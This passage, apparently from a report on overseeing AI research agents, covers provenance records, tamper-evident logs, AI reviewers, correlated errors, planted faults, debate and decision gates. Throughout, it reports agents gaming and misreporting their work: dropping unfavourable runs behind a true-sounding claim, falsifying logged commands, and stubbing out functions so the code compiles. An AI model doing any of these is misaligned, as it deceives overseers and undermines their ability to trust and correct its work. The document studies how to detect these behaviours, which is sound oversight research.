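Over the first four seeds, average loss falls from 2.50 to 2.47, or 1.2 percent. Over all six, it falls only to 2.49, or 0.4 percent. Because the difference between the schedules varies so much from seed to seed, its standard error (how far an average may be off by chance) is about 0.013. That is larger than the improvement of 0.01, so the six seeds together are no real evidence that the new schedule is better.

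The write-up reads, "The new schedule lowers loss by 1.2 percent, averaged over four seeds." This is true of the runs it describes, but it omits the other two seeds, the tuning that only one schedule received, and the fact that the agent chose the comparison. A reviewer who could see only which runs and calculation produced the 1.2 percent would find eight genuine runs, repeat the calculation and get the same answer.

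With the whole record, the reviewer could find the nine runs that the agent launched for this contribution but did not use in the final average, five from the tuning and four with seeds 5 and 6. The reviewer could then check which machines the two runs with a jump in loss had used. If both had used a machine on which other jobs also failed, the agent's explanation would be plausible. If they had used two healthy machines, the schedule would be the more likely cause, and the laboratory would want to know that before using the schedule in a large training run.

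The laboratory could also use its decision records to count what share of such choices people make.

### Checking a report claim by claim

Rasheed and colleagues want agents to produce claim–evidence links as they write. They call a research agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, using only its output, its provenance graph and the sources it cites. An agent does not qualify if reviewers have to repeat the experiments or piece together the reasoning from logs.

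Their graph has nodes for sources, reasoning steps and claims. A link between two nodes can mean that one supports, contradicts or refines the other, or is a prerequisite for it, and each supporting link has a strength from 0 to 1. They propose four measures:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to sources.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source really implies the claim, judged by whether the strength of the link exceeds a set threshold.
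- Contradiction transparency is the share of existing conflicts between sources that the agent reports.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

A citation can lead to a real paper that doesn't support the claim, so soundness is separate from coverage. Rasheed and colleagues cite an evaluation of deep research systems (agents that search the literature and write reports) in which citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 percent.

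One worked example is a report on whether language models answer questions more accurately when they can look up documents. In the version without visible reasoning, a reader can trace one of the three claims (coverage 0.33), one of the four citations is sound (soundness 0.25), and the report mentions neither of two conflicts (transparency 0). In the version with visible reasoning, the agent limits its claims to what the sources support. For instance, it reports that lookup helps models with under a billion parameters, while much larger ones do as well or better without it. This version scores 1 on all three measures.

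That example is the only demonstration in the paper, which includes no experiment with working agents and no study of human auditors. The example doesn't measure audit effort, although the proposal is meant to make verification easier. It also counts two conflicts in one version and one in the other, even though both versions have the same sources and, by the paper's definition, the number should depend only on the sources. Different auditors might therefore score the same report differently.

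A bigger problem is that the scores depend on what goes into the graph. If the agent linked its 1.2 percent claim to the eight runs it used and left out the rest, the claim would have full coverage and a sound source, and no conflict would appear. An auditor can calculate contradiction transparency only by finding the conflicts independently, and so must check the claim–evidence links against a complete list of runs from another source.

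Rasheed and colleagues argue convincingly that better models won't make such graphs unnecessary, because even a correct report needs traceable sources so that readers know which source supports which claim. To the objection that graphs cost too much, they reply that automated checks take milliseconds per claim and that agents which organise their tasks as graphs have saved money. But those savings came from solving tasks, not auditing reports, and a fast check is useful only if it correctly determines whether a source implies a claim. They have a better reply to the objection about delay, which is that verification slows the writing, but finding a faulty claim later can take an expert as long as the original research.

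### Drift that a code comparison does not show

Reviewers of code usually read a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions. Casserini and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the 'Diff'* that diffs hide what they call agentic entropy, the gradual divergence between what agents do and how people meant the system to work as a whole. Each change may run correctly and pass its tests while the overall design deteriorates.

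In their example, a web application's rules require all database requests to go through one module. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue by caching frequently used data. The agent adds the cache but fills it by querying the database directly, which breaks the rule. The catalogue gets faster, the tests pass, and the query looks ordinary in the diff.

Casserini and colleagues propose writing such design rules in a form software can read, recording the agent's plans and tool calls, and displaying those records as a graph. A detector compares each step with the rules. In the example, it would find the agent's stated plan to query the database directly "for lower latency" and flag the conflict to a reviewer.

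They haven't tested this, and the example doesn't quite prove their point. The forbidden query is visible in the diff, so a reviewer who knew the rule or an automatic code check could catch it without any record of the agent's reasoning. In a harder case they describe, an agent tidying up old code removes a delay that looks pointless but prevents a rare timing fault. Nobody wrote down why the delay was there, so the detector would have no rule to check the change against. A decision record from when somebody added the delay would have helped more.

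Drift within a single change is easier to measure. In *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), one AI model writes a plain list of the changes in a diff without seeing the agent's summary. Another compares this list with the inferred request, marks each requested item as met, partly met or unmet, and notes changes that nobody asked for. The researchers built a test set of 118 diffs that people had scored for drift. The method could detect an agent doing more than a user asked, but it might miss twenty individually reasonable changes that together undermine a design.

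There is some evidence that drift makes later work harder. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compares how often agents complete a second change when a person made the first and when an agent did. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, four models did 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points worse when they built on agent code. In one smaller comparison, a model solved 18 of 36 problems on agent code and 17 on human code. The losses are small, which fits the finding in *Built on Broken Assumptions* that verified agent code is nearly as good a base as human code. But tests may not exercise the part of the code that drifted, and these figures cover only one further change, so they can't show whether the harm accumulates over many, as Casserini and colleagues expect.

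### When the record is too long to read

A complete action log can be too long to read, just like the work it describes. Suppose each of the 600 weekly contributions produces a 100,000-word transcript. At 250 words a minute, one transcript takes nearly seven hours to read and all 600 take 4,000 hours, while the five reviewers have 100 hours.

Recording everything is therefore useful mainly for looking things up. A reviewer can go straight to the record of one decision, and software can run the same query on all 600 contributions, for example to list the runs an agent launched but left out of its analysis. Most of those omissions will be harmless, such as a run that stopped because of a typo, but the list is a good starting point for triage and would include both the learning-rate claim and the web-page filter. AI could summarize the logs instead, but then somebody would have to check the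 summaries.

Detailed records also help after something has gone wrong. For Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Redwood's chief scientist and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They used more than a thousand transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct how about 1,200 agents had communicated and divided up work.

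### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Decision records for agents rely heavily on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls such text faithful only if the written steps influence the conclusion. If the text is also complete, people can rely on it to predict the model's behaviour. Unfaithful text can lead people to look for the wrong fault. In the paper's hypothetical example, a self-driving car detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a fixed sign, while its written reasoning reports no obstacles. Engineers who believed the text would look for a failure to detect the cyclist.

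Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that relies on the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, mentioned the hint less than 20 percent of the time. These models are still more faithful than models without that training. The paper also argues that a task's difficulty affects how much the written reasoning matters to the answer, so results from short questions may not apply to a week of experiments.

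*Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds similar gaps with requests that are less artificial than planted hints. In one, a user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". In 29 of 30 responses, the model described the real Wilson, who sought peace, and its reasoning gave no sign that it was overriding the request. Nobody could have predicted the result from what the model wrote, although it had not stated a false reason. A research agent could depart from its instructions in the same way.

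Stored reasoning still has some value as evidence. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews earlier tests, mentions one finding that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than its visible output, which is a reason to store the reasoning as well as the agent's closing summary. It also warns that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they omit important factors. A suspicious sentence in a chain of thought is therefore worth investigating, but finding none is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

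A laboratory can also test an agent's stated reason by experiment, which is hard to do with a human colleague. The agent left out the runs with seeds 5 and 6 because, it said, a hardware fault had caused their jumps in loss. Someone could rerun the agent twenty times from the same point, showing it the same jumps but with final losses that favour the new schedule. If the agent then kept those runs, the fault was probably not its real reason for leaving them out. This test takes too much work to repeat for every choice, but it is reasonable for one that decides whether a large training run goes ahead.

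### Who keeps the record

An agent's notes may contain careless errors or be falsified to pass a check. The list of training runs should therefore come from the job scheduler, and the prompts from a wrapper like the one in PROV-AGENT. A wrapper records only what passes through it, so the laboratory also has to block other routes or compare several records. If the scheduler lists 17 jobs and the agent's notebook mentions 12, someone should find out what the other five were.

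PROV can show who supplied each part of a record. Users can group statements into a "bundle" and record the bundle's author and date. A reviewer could then see that the list of runs came from the job system and the explanation about hardware came from the agent, and give them different weight.

Somebody could still alter a record afterwards. Tamper-evident logging makes such changes detectable by means of a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data and that changes completely if the data changes at all. Each new fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

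hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function and hᵢ is the resulting fingerprint. If an agent deletes entry 40, which records the run with seed 5, every fingerprint from that point on will be wrong. The laboratory has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint where agents can't reach it, or an agent could recalculate the whole chain.

This method protects entries only after the system has written them. In the investigation at OpenAI, about 7 percent of the transcripts that investigators evaluated were false in small ways because agents had made the log show a different command from the one they ran. A chain of fingerprints would have preserved those false entries unchanged. To detect them, investigators need a second record from a system that the agent doesn't control, such as the machine that executed the command.

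### Costs and secrets

Software can capture prompts, runs and code versions with little extra work for researchers. Decision records take more effort, because somebody has to state the options and the reasons. If people must do this for every small choice, they will soon write as little as possible. A laboratory could require decision records only for choices that can change a conclusion, such as which comparison to make, what to measure and which runs to leave out. For the learning-rate claim, that would mean perhaps four entries, which a reviewer could read in two minutes.

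Complete records also collect a laboratory's secrets in one place, since prompts and responses may contain passwords, personal data or unpublished methods. Anyone who stole the full history of a research project would learn much more than from its final code. A W3C example shows one way to limit this exposure. Some of the emails behind a publication are open only to members, and the provenance record refers to them by an identifier without including their text. An outsider can see that a request for approval exists and where it belongs in the process, but an auditor would have to read the email to find out whether the request mentioned the runs with seeds 5 and 6.

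## Using AI reviewers and mechanical checks

A complete record of an agent's work helps only if somebody or something checks the work against it, and the five reviewers in the invented laboratory have 100 hours a week for 600 contributions. Software can take on part of the checking, but every aid leaves the person with something to take on trust:

| Aid | What it produces | What the person still has to trust |
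|---|---|---|
| Mechanical checks (tests, reruns, formal proofs) | A pass or a fail, by fixed rules | That a pass means what they think it means |
| AI reviewers | A list of suspected faults | That few faults are missing from the list |
| AI assistants that explain work | An account of what an agent or model did, and why | That the account is true and omits nothing important |

The result of a mechanical check doesn't depend on a model's judgement, at least if people wrote the check and agents can't alter it. But the check may not test what the person wants to know. Rerunning the analysis behind the learning-rate claim, for instance, would only give 1.2 percent again. Training with both schedules on six new seeds would test the claim itself, but it would take twelve more runs.

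### Porting Bun to another language

A software project from May 2026 gives some idea of how far tests can replace reading code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a program Sumner created for running JavaScript outside a browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, and Sumner thinks three engineers who knew it well would have needed about a year to translate it. He supervised the work alone, with up to 64 instances of Claude running at once, and merged the result after 11 days.

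For each piece of code, one instance wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The compiler was the first mechanical check, and at one stage it reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, and Claude began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty ones, which compile without doing the original work. He then told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of comment to justify it, and a few hours later the problem had stopped.

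The tests were harder to satisfy that way. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on the old and new versions. On one Linux system they made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the system was running the tests and not skipping them, then merged the port once every test passed on all platforms.

The port still broke at least 19 things that had worked before, though the team has since fixed them all. In one case, a line of code looked much the same in both languages, but Rust removes that kind of line from the version that users get. The line included a step that Bun's development server needed, so a feature failed for users but worked in the developers' test builds. In another, a placeholder value cut the number of file names the program could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently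 none of the tests did.

The new version also fixes 128 bugs that occur in the last Zig release. That release had presumably passed the same tests, so the suite had failed to catch these bugs before the port began.

The change added just over a million lines. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a full working year, to read it. Sumner compared much of the code with the Zig original himself, but he also relied on checking that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. When something went wrong, he corrected the instructions that had produced the fault instead of the faulty code. That seems a good use of limited attention, since one correction then applies to every file the agents have yet to write.

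Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account isn't independent. Willison (2026) checked one part of it, the statement that Claude Code has run on the port since June. He searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet out, which supports the statement.

A port is close to the best case for mechanical checks because the old program defines the right answer for almost every input. The web-page filter has no older version to compare it against. An agent could write tests for the filter, but an agent that treats crashed runs as irrelevant won't write a test for them.

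### What a proof checker verifies

A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a mathematical conclusion holds in every case, whereas software tests try only particular inputs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of them produced by a model it had not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and that a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean proof.

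One day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the sign error in an internal audit, while Infobae's later article says that experts detected it.

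Mathematicians had similar trouble to the five reviewers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. The list of summaries alone ran to about 40 pages. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have started by releasing the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. A laboratory could likewise use mechanically checked work at once and hold the rest until somebody has examined it.

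Because Lean checks every step, nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. But Lean verifies only the formal statement, and a person has to judge whether that statement matches the paper's claim. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A reader who assumes ordinary subtraction could misread what Lean has verified. Definitions can mislead in the same way. If a definition is so strict that no object meets it, Lean will accept a proof that all such objects have any given property.

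Reading the statement is still far less work than reading the proof. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician writes that with a Lean proof, they would only need to understand the technical terms in the theorem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, which fill 249 pages and each have a Lean proof. Someone who only wants to know whether those results are true can read the formal statements and the definitions behind them and skip most of the pages.

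Someone who wants to know why a result is true needs the paper, but its proof may differ from the one Lean checked. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the result stands, but mathematicians who read the paper were studying an argument that Lean had not checked.

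Lean proofs used to take too much work for most research. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from a 2005 estimate that translating one page of an undergraduate textbook into formal language takes 40 hours. He assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, so the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would take 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI's model took 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the 17 elapsed hours may include many agents working in parallel, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, formal proofs have clearly become easy enough to produce that a laboratory could reasonably ask agents for one wherever their work includes a mathematical claim.

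### What AI reviewers catch

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, and people increasingly ask a second model to check the first one's work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who says that staff have "really no choice" but to have one instance of the Astra model read what another produced. He adds that about one model generation ago, people were still reading the code.

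A second model's opinion can be hard to use. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the 722 manuscripts. The model called at least one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination". Either the manuscript or the verdict is wrong, and a person who can't follow the proof can't tell which. AI reviewers are more useful when they point to a specific fault that a person or a program can confirm.

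Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on the company's own history and found that, if it had examined every change, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. All of these bugs had passed the checks in place at the time, so the figure estimates how much the reviewer would have added to those checks. Its catch rate for bugs in general could be much higher.

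A reviewer could reach that figure by flagging nearly everything, so the rate of false alarms matters too. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers mark less than 1 percent of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. That is impressive if engineers mark every incorrect one, but it doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer misses. The company also describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped people from logging in to a service. The reviewer flagged it, and the engineer said they wouldn't have noticed the problem.

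AI reviewers can also produce more findings than people have time to read. Among changes of more than 1,000 lines, 84 percent get findings, with an average of 7.5. If all of the invented laboratory's 600 contributions were that large, the reviewer would produce at least 3,800 findings a week. Spending two minutes on each would take about 127 hours, more than the five human reviewers have between them. Agents would have to deal with most of the findings, as they did in the Bun port, and people would see only a selection.

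What a reviewer catches depends on what it can see. In the Bun port, each reviewing instance was told to assume the code was wrong and saw the changes without the reasoning of the instance that wrote them, so a plausible explanation couldn't influence it. One reviewer found code that compiled and looked reasonable but handed memory to a library and then released it too early, so the library would use the memory after its release and release it again. For research, a reviewer also needs the job scheduler's list of runs, since code changes don't show which runs an analysis left out.

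Training research agents to satisfy an AI reviewer would remove many faults, but the agents could also learn to produce faults that the reviewer overlooks, just as training on human approval selects for errors that people miss. A laboratory could keep one reviewer out of training and use it only for audits. It could not then use that reviewer's findings to correct the agents directly, but the findings would remain better evidence of the quality of the agents' work.

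### When two checkers miss the same faults

Suppose the invented laboratory's AI reviewer catches 80 percent of the week's 30 faulty contributions and never rejects sound work. It sends back 24, and 6 remain among the 576 it approves. The five human reviewers then examine 200 of the 576 at random, which include about two of the six on average. How many they catch depends on how well they recognise faults that the AI has missed:

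| | People find 70% of what the AI missed | People find 30% of what the AI missed |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the AI leaves | 6 | 6 |
| Of these, in the human sample | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Caught by people | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Still undetected | 4.5 | 5.4 |

Without the AI reviewer, people would examine a random 200 of the 600, catching 7 faults and missing 23. The AI reviewer is therefore well worth using in both columns, and the human sample catches few of the faults that the AI reviewer misses.

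The right-hand column may be closer to the truth even if people catch 70 percent of faults overall. Suppose, as before, that 20 of the 30 faults are bugs in code and 10 are faulty analyses, and that the AI catches all 20 bugs and 4 of the faulty analyses. People who review the same contributions with the same files catch 18 of the bugs and 3 of the faulty analyses, or 70 percent of all 30 faults. But the six faults the AI misses are all faulty analyses, and people catch only 30 percent of faulty analyses.

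Correlated errors are errors that two checkers tend to miss together. The chance that a fault gets past both is:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(person misses, given that the AI missed)

If the errors were independent, the chance of both missing a fault would be 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent, and 1.8 of the 30 faults would remain after a full review by both. With the correlation, the chance is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percent, and 4.2 remain.

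Comparing the two lists of findings can hide the problem. Ecologists count animals with a standard method that estimates a hidden total from two independent searches. It multiplies the number found by one search by the number found by the other, then divides by the number found by both. If the AI and the people both reviewed all 600 contributions separately, the AI would find 24 faults, people would find 21, and about 19.2 would be on both lists. The estimated total would be 24 × 21 / 19.2 ≈ 26.3. The two lists together would contain 25.8 different faults on average, so the laboratory would conclude that about half a fault remained undetected, when the actual number would be about four.

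A second AI reviewer may add even less than a person. A reviewer with an 80 percent catch rate would leave 1.2 of the six faults on average if its errors were independent of the first one's, but might leave all six if it were the same model with the same instructions and files. Besides shared weights and training data, Bowkis and colleagues point to training against the same reward model (which scores answers during training), whose biases every agent inherits. They add that such dependencies can exist within a group even when no two members seem related. A model from another developer, or one that gets the logs instead of the code, would probably make fewer of the same errors, but a laboratory would have to measure how many fewer.

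### Measuring misses with planted faults

The human sample contains too few faults to provide that measurement. Suppose people find one fault among the 200 contributions they examine. If they recognise every fault they see, the 576 approved contributions could contain between almost none and about 16 faults, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If they catch only 30 percent of what the AI missed, the upper limit rises to about 53. The AI caught 24 faults, so its true catch rate could be between about 30 percent and nearly 100 percent.

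Collecting results for many weeks would narrow this range, but a low count could still mean either that the AI reviewer misses few faults or that the human reviewers catch few of them. The human reviewers will find about 1.5 faults a week if the AI misses 6 and they catch 70 percent of those they see, or if the AI misses 14 and they catch 30 percent. The two cases give the same count because it depends on the number of faults the AI misses multiplied by the share the humans catch.

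Planted faults can show how much reviewers miss, because the laboratory knows where the faults are. It could put 100 known faults into copies of sound contributions and give them to the AI reviewer. If the reviewer flagged 80, its catch rate on such faults would probably lie between 71 and 87 percent. The laboratory could then mix the 20 faulty copies that the AI approved with 80 sound contributions and give all 100 to its human reviewers without telling them which were faulty. This would take 50 hours, half of a week's capacity. If people found six of the 20, they would be catching about 30 percent of what the AI misses. Twenty faults are enough to distinguish 30 percent from 70, so the laboratory would know that the right-hand column applied.

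Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. One remedy is to reuse real faults that previously went undetected, as Anthropic did with its past incidents. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would produce a catalogue of the errors that each review method misses. Chan and colleagues propose a related exercise, "oversight red-teaming", in which a laboratory directs an AI system to sabotage its research and checks whether the normal safeguards detect it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this tests the automated safeguards more than it tests the people. Giving people the faults that the AI reviewer missed would test both.

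These tests don't cover faults that nobody thought to plant. The laboratory would also have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the research agents or the reviewer, because either change could alter which faults get through.

### Assistants that explain the work

An AI assistant can also help people by explaining what an agent or model did, so that they can judge it themselves. Transluce, a research organisation that builds such assistants, argues that developers can train them to be better than people at particular oversight tasks without making them more capable in general. Its main reason is that many questions about AI systems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding a conversation in which a model gives harmful advice may take an enormous search, but confirming that the advice is harmful is usually easy, and another model can often do it. Developers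 can therefore produce training data with computing power instead of human labour.

Transluce's clearest result concerns explanations of neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant to describe which text makes a given neuron respond. They scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's behaviour:

1. The assistant writes a description, such as "responds to dates".
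2. Another language model, which has only the description, predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each word of some text.
3. A program compares the predictions with the neuron's actual responses.
4. The assistant trains on the descriptions that gave the best predictions.

The resulting assistant, built from an 8-billion-parameter model, gave better explanations than GPT-4, a general-purpose model that was probably about ten times as large. The score depends on real measurements, so an explanation can't do well just by sounding convincing. But it can still do well by suiting the model that makes the predictions instead of human readers. Transluce acknowledges that this probably happens to some extent, though when its researchers compared explanations by hand, those with higher scores seemed better.

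A neuron's responses are easier to measure than an agent's reason for leaving out two training runs, but the same approach could still work for some questions about research. If an assistant reports that the agent excludes runs only after hardware faults, the laboratory can test this by rerunning the agent, just as it could test the agent's own stated reason. An explanation of why one research direction looked more promising than another would be much harder to score.

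Bowkis and colleagues suggest scoring summaries of whole bodies of research in a similar way. An agent would periodically produce a few new pieces of research that capture what a large collection had established. Another agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. Better predictions would earn the summaries a higher score. People could keep up with ten such pieces but not with 600 contributions. However, the score rewards agreement with the original conclusions, including the wrong ones. If one of those conclusions is that the web-page filter adds two points, a summary that leads a reader to predict two points gets full marks, even if the four crashed runs would have changed the answer.

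As a more direct measure, Transluce proposes asking people questions about the AI system after they have used the assistant and counting how many they answer correctly. This would also test whether they understood the explanation, since people can misunderstand even a correct one.

### Debate and decomposition

Every AI reviewer or assistant needs to be checked. If another AI does the checking, that AI needs to be checked too, and the chain ends only at a judgement that a person is able to make. Researchers have proposed two main ways of reaching such a judgement.

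In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers. For the web-page filter, it might go like this:

1. One system claims that the filter adds two points on the mathematics benchmark.
2. Its opponent attacks the weakest part of the argument, which is that the comparison leaves out four crashed runs.
3. The first system replies that the crashes had nothing to do with the filter. The opponent says that all four runs used it.
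4. A person looks up those four runs in the job scheduler's records and decides who is right.

The person checks one fact instead of a whole contribution. In training, the winning system gets a reward, so both systems should learn to expose false claims and avoid claims the other can refute.

Recursive decomposition instead divides the work into smaller questions. To judge whether the filter helps, a person might ask whether the two sets of runs differed only in the filter, whether the analysis included every run, and whether the benchmark measures the right skill. AI assistants help with each question and split any that are still too hard. People check the smallest questions, and their answers combine into an overall judgement. In recursive reward modelling, one version of this idea, developers train assistants on simpler evaluation tasks, then use those assistants to help people with harder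 ones.

Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to using these methods for safety research. The first is that some of the small questions will still need judgement, such as how much a test on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a different one, and experts may disagree. Decomposition is still useful if each question is easier than the original, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. The second is combining the answers when they share assumptions, as in the example of the ten papers on scheming. A person might judge each paper correctly and still not know how much they prove together, and existing protocols have no satisfactory way to work that out.

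Debate can also fail because of correlated errors. If both systems come from the same model and neither identifies the crashed runs as important, neither mentions them and the person never looks them up. Researchers could plant faults to estimate how often this happens.

Experiments so far give limited support for debate. In a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, weaker models judged arguments by stronger ones. The judges reached the right answer more often after a debate than after hearing a single AI that might be arguing for the wrong answer. Debate also worked better than having the judges answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results on other tasks were mixed. A person who hasn't read an agent's transcript is in a similar position to that judge, so the result is mildly encouraging for reviewing large volumes of work. However, the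 study used questions with known answers rather than weeks of research.

Bodkin and colleagues say there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. Laboratories publish little about how they train their models, so some may use the protocols privately. Companies describe simpler arrangements, in which one model criticises another's work and a person supervises, as in the Bun port. To find out whether debate would do better, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that are easy for an expert to judge but hard for other people. Non-experts would judge the work with and without the protocol, and comparing their judgments with the expert's would show whether it had helped.

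## Placing human decisions before and during the work

Stored records and AI reviewers help people judge work that agents have already done. By then, an agent has decided what to compare, what to measure and which runs to count, and a person who disagrees can only reject the result or have the work redone. Some researchers therefore argue that people should guide AI-driven research while it is under way instead of inspecting it afterwards. They worry that a laboratory that uses people only as reviewers will come to see them as a bottleneck and eventually remove them.

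The argument is strongest for exploratory research. If an agent has a fixed target, such as making a training program run faster, someone can test at the end whether it succeeded. An agent following up something odd in a model's behaviour has no defined end point and has to keep choosing which lines of work to pursue. An early wrong conclusion can spoil everything that builds on it, and the final report may cover only the lines the agent kept.

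### What people know at the start

Early decisions affect the most work, but people make them with the least information. Suppose an agent is about to spend ten days on a project with a design flaw that would make the result useless. An expert who reads the plan has a 30 percent chance of spotting the flaw. That chance rises to 60 percent after a two-day pilot and 80 percent after all ten days.

| When the expert decides | Average days wasted | Chance that the flawed result goes into use |
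|---|---|---|
| Before the start | 7 | 70% |
| After a two-day pilot | 5.2 | 40% |
| At the end | 10 | 20% |

With these invented figures, deciding after the pilot saves the most work, but a review at the end prevents the largest number of flawed results from being used, so guidance can't simply replace review. The pilot also has to be informative enough to justify waiting for it. If it raised the chance of spotting the flaw only to 35 percent, the expert would do better to decide before the start.

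The start can also be the wrong time for a human decision. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the experts would probably have approved the agents' first ideas, and the agents went wrong only when they dropped those ideas. A person who had to agree before the agents gave up an approach would have had a better chance of helping.

People who make decisions before seeing the results know less, but they can't pick the measure that makes the results look best. Scientists preregister studies for this reason, committing to a question and an analysis before they see any results. For the learning-rate claim, a researcher could have decided in advance that the analysis may leave out a run only if other jobs also failed on the same machine. The agent then could not have dropped seeds 5 and 6 just because their loss jumped.

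### Which choices deserve a gate

A decision gate is a fixed point at which work may not continue until a person has made a specified choice. Unlike escalation, it doesn't depend on the agent having doubts. Four kinds of choice seem to deserve one:

| Choice | Reason for a gate | Example for the web-page filter |
|---|---|---|
| The question | All later work depends on it | Is a possible gain in mathematics worth thirty training runs? |
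| The measure of success | Agents work towards whatever it rewards | Which benchmark, and how large a gain counts? |
| Data exclusions | A few missing results can reverse a conclusion | May the analysis leave out crashed runs? |
| Irreversible or very costly steps | Later review can't undo them | Should the next large training run use the filter? |

The invented laboratory doesn't have enough reviewer time to put every contribution through all four gates. At five minutes per gate, 600 contributions would take 200 hours a week, and its five reviewers have 100 hours in total. If the contributions instead belonged to 60 projects, and a person spent 15 minutes at each of a project's four gates, the gates would take 60 hours. That would leave 40 hours for review, enough for 80 contributions instead of 200. Reviewers who choose contributions at random and catch 70 percent of the faults in them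 would then catch about three faults a week instead of seven, so the gates would have to prevent at least four a week to make up the difference.

People also have to pay attention at the approval gates. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, about 70 percent of survey respondents said they paid close attention, while a quarter said their attention was limited or had declined. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything." The 70 percent figure is probably too high, because respondents were describing their own diligence and because most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

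Some interviewees avoided the problem by setting limits beforehand, such as directories an agent can't touch. A fixed limit needs no attention once set, so it makes sense to use one wherever a reviewer would always say no, and to keep the gates for choices that depend on the case.

### An experiment with three gates

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested gates in a system for economics and social science research. Agents proposed questions, planned analyses and drafted papers using four datasets, three on health and one from population registers of China's Qing dynasty. The researchers fixed the design, scoring and main hypotheses before collecting results.

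They compared two versions of the system, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The constrained version followed three rules:

- The language model handles only reasoning, such as proposing questions and interpreting results.
- Prewritten code prepares the data and calculates the estimates.
- A person decides at three gates, which cover the research question, the identification strategy (the argument that the numbers show a cause and not just a correlation) and publication.

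In the unconstrained version, the model wrote its own code for the data and estimates, and each stage followed automatically from the last. Three experts graded 100 runs of each version:

| | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| The data could answer the question | 83% | 37% |
| The causal argument was credible | 65% | 31% |
| The text matched the results | 78% | 29% |
| The run counted as a failure | 16% | 72% |

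Invented references and other fabrications were the main fault in 21 unconstrained runs but only 3 constrained ones.

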